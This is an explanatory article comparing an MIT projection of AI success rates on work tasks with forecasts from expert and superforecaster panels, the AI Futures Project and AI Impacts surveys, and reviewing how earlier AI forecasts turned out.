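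Pauses can also create a gap between what AI can do and what the public can use. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. The survey dates progress by public releases, so an unreleased model doesn't count toward the trend, however capable it is.

### Which doubts matter for 2030

The most direct reason to doubt the 2030 projection is that 0.41 may never have been the long-term pace. If the fitted period included a one-time gain from reasoning, the projection is already too high, whatever happens to chips and budgets. Epoch's index has kept rising, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out for job tasks. A pause would have to last years to have a similar effect.

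Shortages of money, electricity or chips are a smaller threat to the 2030 figure. Companies are already paying for the next few years of growth, and Epoch found no technical barrier before 2030. A spending cut in 2027 or 2028 would still lower the projected success rate somewhat, especially if large models gain as little from extra compute as the less favourable estimate suggests.

These limits matter much more for the date of near-perfect performance. By the early 2030s, keeping compute growing fourfold a year would require companies to invest more than any industry ever has, or chips and algorithms to improve much faster than before. If the yearly gain stayed at 0.41 until January 2030 and then halved, the 2030 success rate would match the projection, but 99% success on the median task would come in mid-2039 instead of late 2034.

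## What expert panels forecast

Human forecasters can consider doubts about chips, money and reasoning models that a fitted trend doesn't include. But few of their published forecasts specify a success rate, a kind of task and a date, all of which are needed for comparison with the MIT projection. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has collected some that specify all three.

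The forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. At launch, the institute had also recruited 60 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, and 1,400 members of the public. It reweights the public's answers to match the US population.

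### Eight-hour software tasks

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel how long the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tests would be at the end of 2026, and when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks in those tests that take a human expert eight hours or more. The first two columns of figures below are the median answers from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the last is calculated from them.

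| Group | Best 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 50% chance of 80% success at eight hours | Implied doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | By 2030 | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | By 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | By 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians.

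For 2026, the experts expected horizons to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months, which means doubling every seven months, roughly METR's older pace. Their date for eight-hour tasks implies a drastic slowdown after that. If horizons kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos Preview figure, they would reach eight hours in early 2027. At the recent pace of doubling every four months, they would reach it in the autumn of 2026. FRI reports the median answer to each question separately, so few panellists may hold both views.

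A model could reach an 80% horizon of eight hours well before anyone can show that it has. By Ord's ratio, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 25 hours, and the flatter curves of recent models would put it at 40 hours or more. Both figures are well beyond the 16 hours that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

Reaching it would also leave agents far from near-perfect performance. An agent that fails one in five eight-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 22 minutes, if its chance of failure per minute is constant. If its success curve were as flat as that of Claude Opus 4.5, the limit would be two minutes.

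The MIT formula projects that leading models will reach 80% success on eight-hour text tasks in the spring of 2027, earlier than either the experts or the superforecasters predict. Part of the difference must come from the survey's tasks, which require short texts instead of working software. Still, the MIT projection is slow only in comparison with the most aggressive forecasts.

### A year of programming at 80% success

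Those forecasters include the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Mertens and colleagues describe progress as slower than in that scenario and call their own projections "less extreme".

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition contains no success rate, so the forecasters had to choose one as a stand-in. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo required an 80% time horizon of one year. He had previously required three years, but lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague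 Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

An 80% success rate could be enough to replace a whole engineering department, since programmers can test software and try again, and human teams also fail at year-long projects. The requirement is still demanding because the task is so long. If a year means about 2,000 working hours, an agent that meets it would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 90 hours with a constant failure rate, or about eight hours with a curve like that of Opus 4.5. Kokotajlo therefore expected software agents in 2028 to be more dependable on a full day's work than the MIT formula predicts language models will be on a three-hour writing task before late 2034.

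His date also depends on horizon growth accelerating. Going from 1.5 hours to 2,000 hours takes a little over ten doublings, which would last until the second half of 2029 at a steady four months each. The MIT projection does not include any such acceleration. Task length alone explains little of the disagreement. Applied mechanically, the MIT formula gives 80% success on 2,000-hour tasks in early 2029, because its curve is so flat. That figure is not credible, because a year of programming does not fit into 700 words and the survey has no data on tasks nearly that long.

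By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had itself become wary of time horizons. It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In its simplest version, the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

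Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or late spring 2028. The current uplift is uncertain, however. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees estimate their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, though their estimate is probably biased upwards.

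The group changed its forecasts again on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

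If the yearly gain in the MIT formula doubled from November 2026, the projected success rate on the median task in January 2030 would be 98% instead of 93%, and it would reach 99% in the autumn of 2030 instead of late 2034. That would clearly break the "upper bound", but autumn 2030 is still about three years later than the date some AI Futures forecasters now favour for automating all office work. Most of the remaining gap comes from their expectation that progress will keep accelerating.

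This update warrants some caution. A single METR report influenced it most, and that report concerns one company's research, not how often managers accept AI-written memos. The group's August model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, and Lifland and colleagues have no firm explanation for the miss. They published quickly and acknowledge possible modelling errors. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although OpenAI had paused much of its work only weeks earlier.

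### Most tasks and every task

AI researchers surveyed about the future of AI give much later dates, but for a much harder achievement. AI Impacts, which runs the largest of these surveys, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

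A model with a 99% average success rate on the 11,536 tasks in the MIT pool could still fail every time on 115 of them, and it would not count as high-level machine intelligence until it could do those too. It would also have to do physical work, and do everything more cheaply than people. Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts got very different dates when it asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, although a machine that can do all tasks should be able to do all jobs.

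FRI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is somewhat easier to meet. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert in the spring 2026 survey saw an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The MIT group expects near-perfect success at average-worker quality by about 2035, which is compatible with these later dates because a model could write acceptable contracts 99% of the time and still write worse ones than a top lawyer.

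### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasting panels have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

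Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and their combined forecasts did not clearly beat it either. This gives some support to the MIT method, but the rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. All of the questions also resolved within about three years, while the MIT date for 99% success is more than eight years away.

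The newer panel also underestimated progress. In late 2025 its median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, so luck may explain part of the forecast's error.

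A whole series of misses is harder to attribute to luck. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of the panel. In 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most panellists. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He had assumed that progress would slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, but it didn't. In the latest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024, AI researchers did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the solution formally.

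*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted progress that was too fast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that actual progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. By that measure the forecast was more accurate than most of the panels', although Lifland and colleagues now think that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

Enthusiasts also forecast fairly well in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most of the 421 respondents followed the site, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

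| Test | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress on Cybench, where the failure rate was less than half what they expected. They were too optimistic only on SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting score. Some of them forecast a score near the top, arguing that scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the test's problems were faulty, and so doubted that these had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty problems could have limited even a perfect model to about 84%, below the 88% that the forecasters expected.
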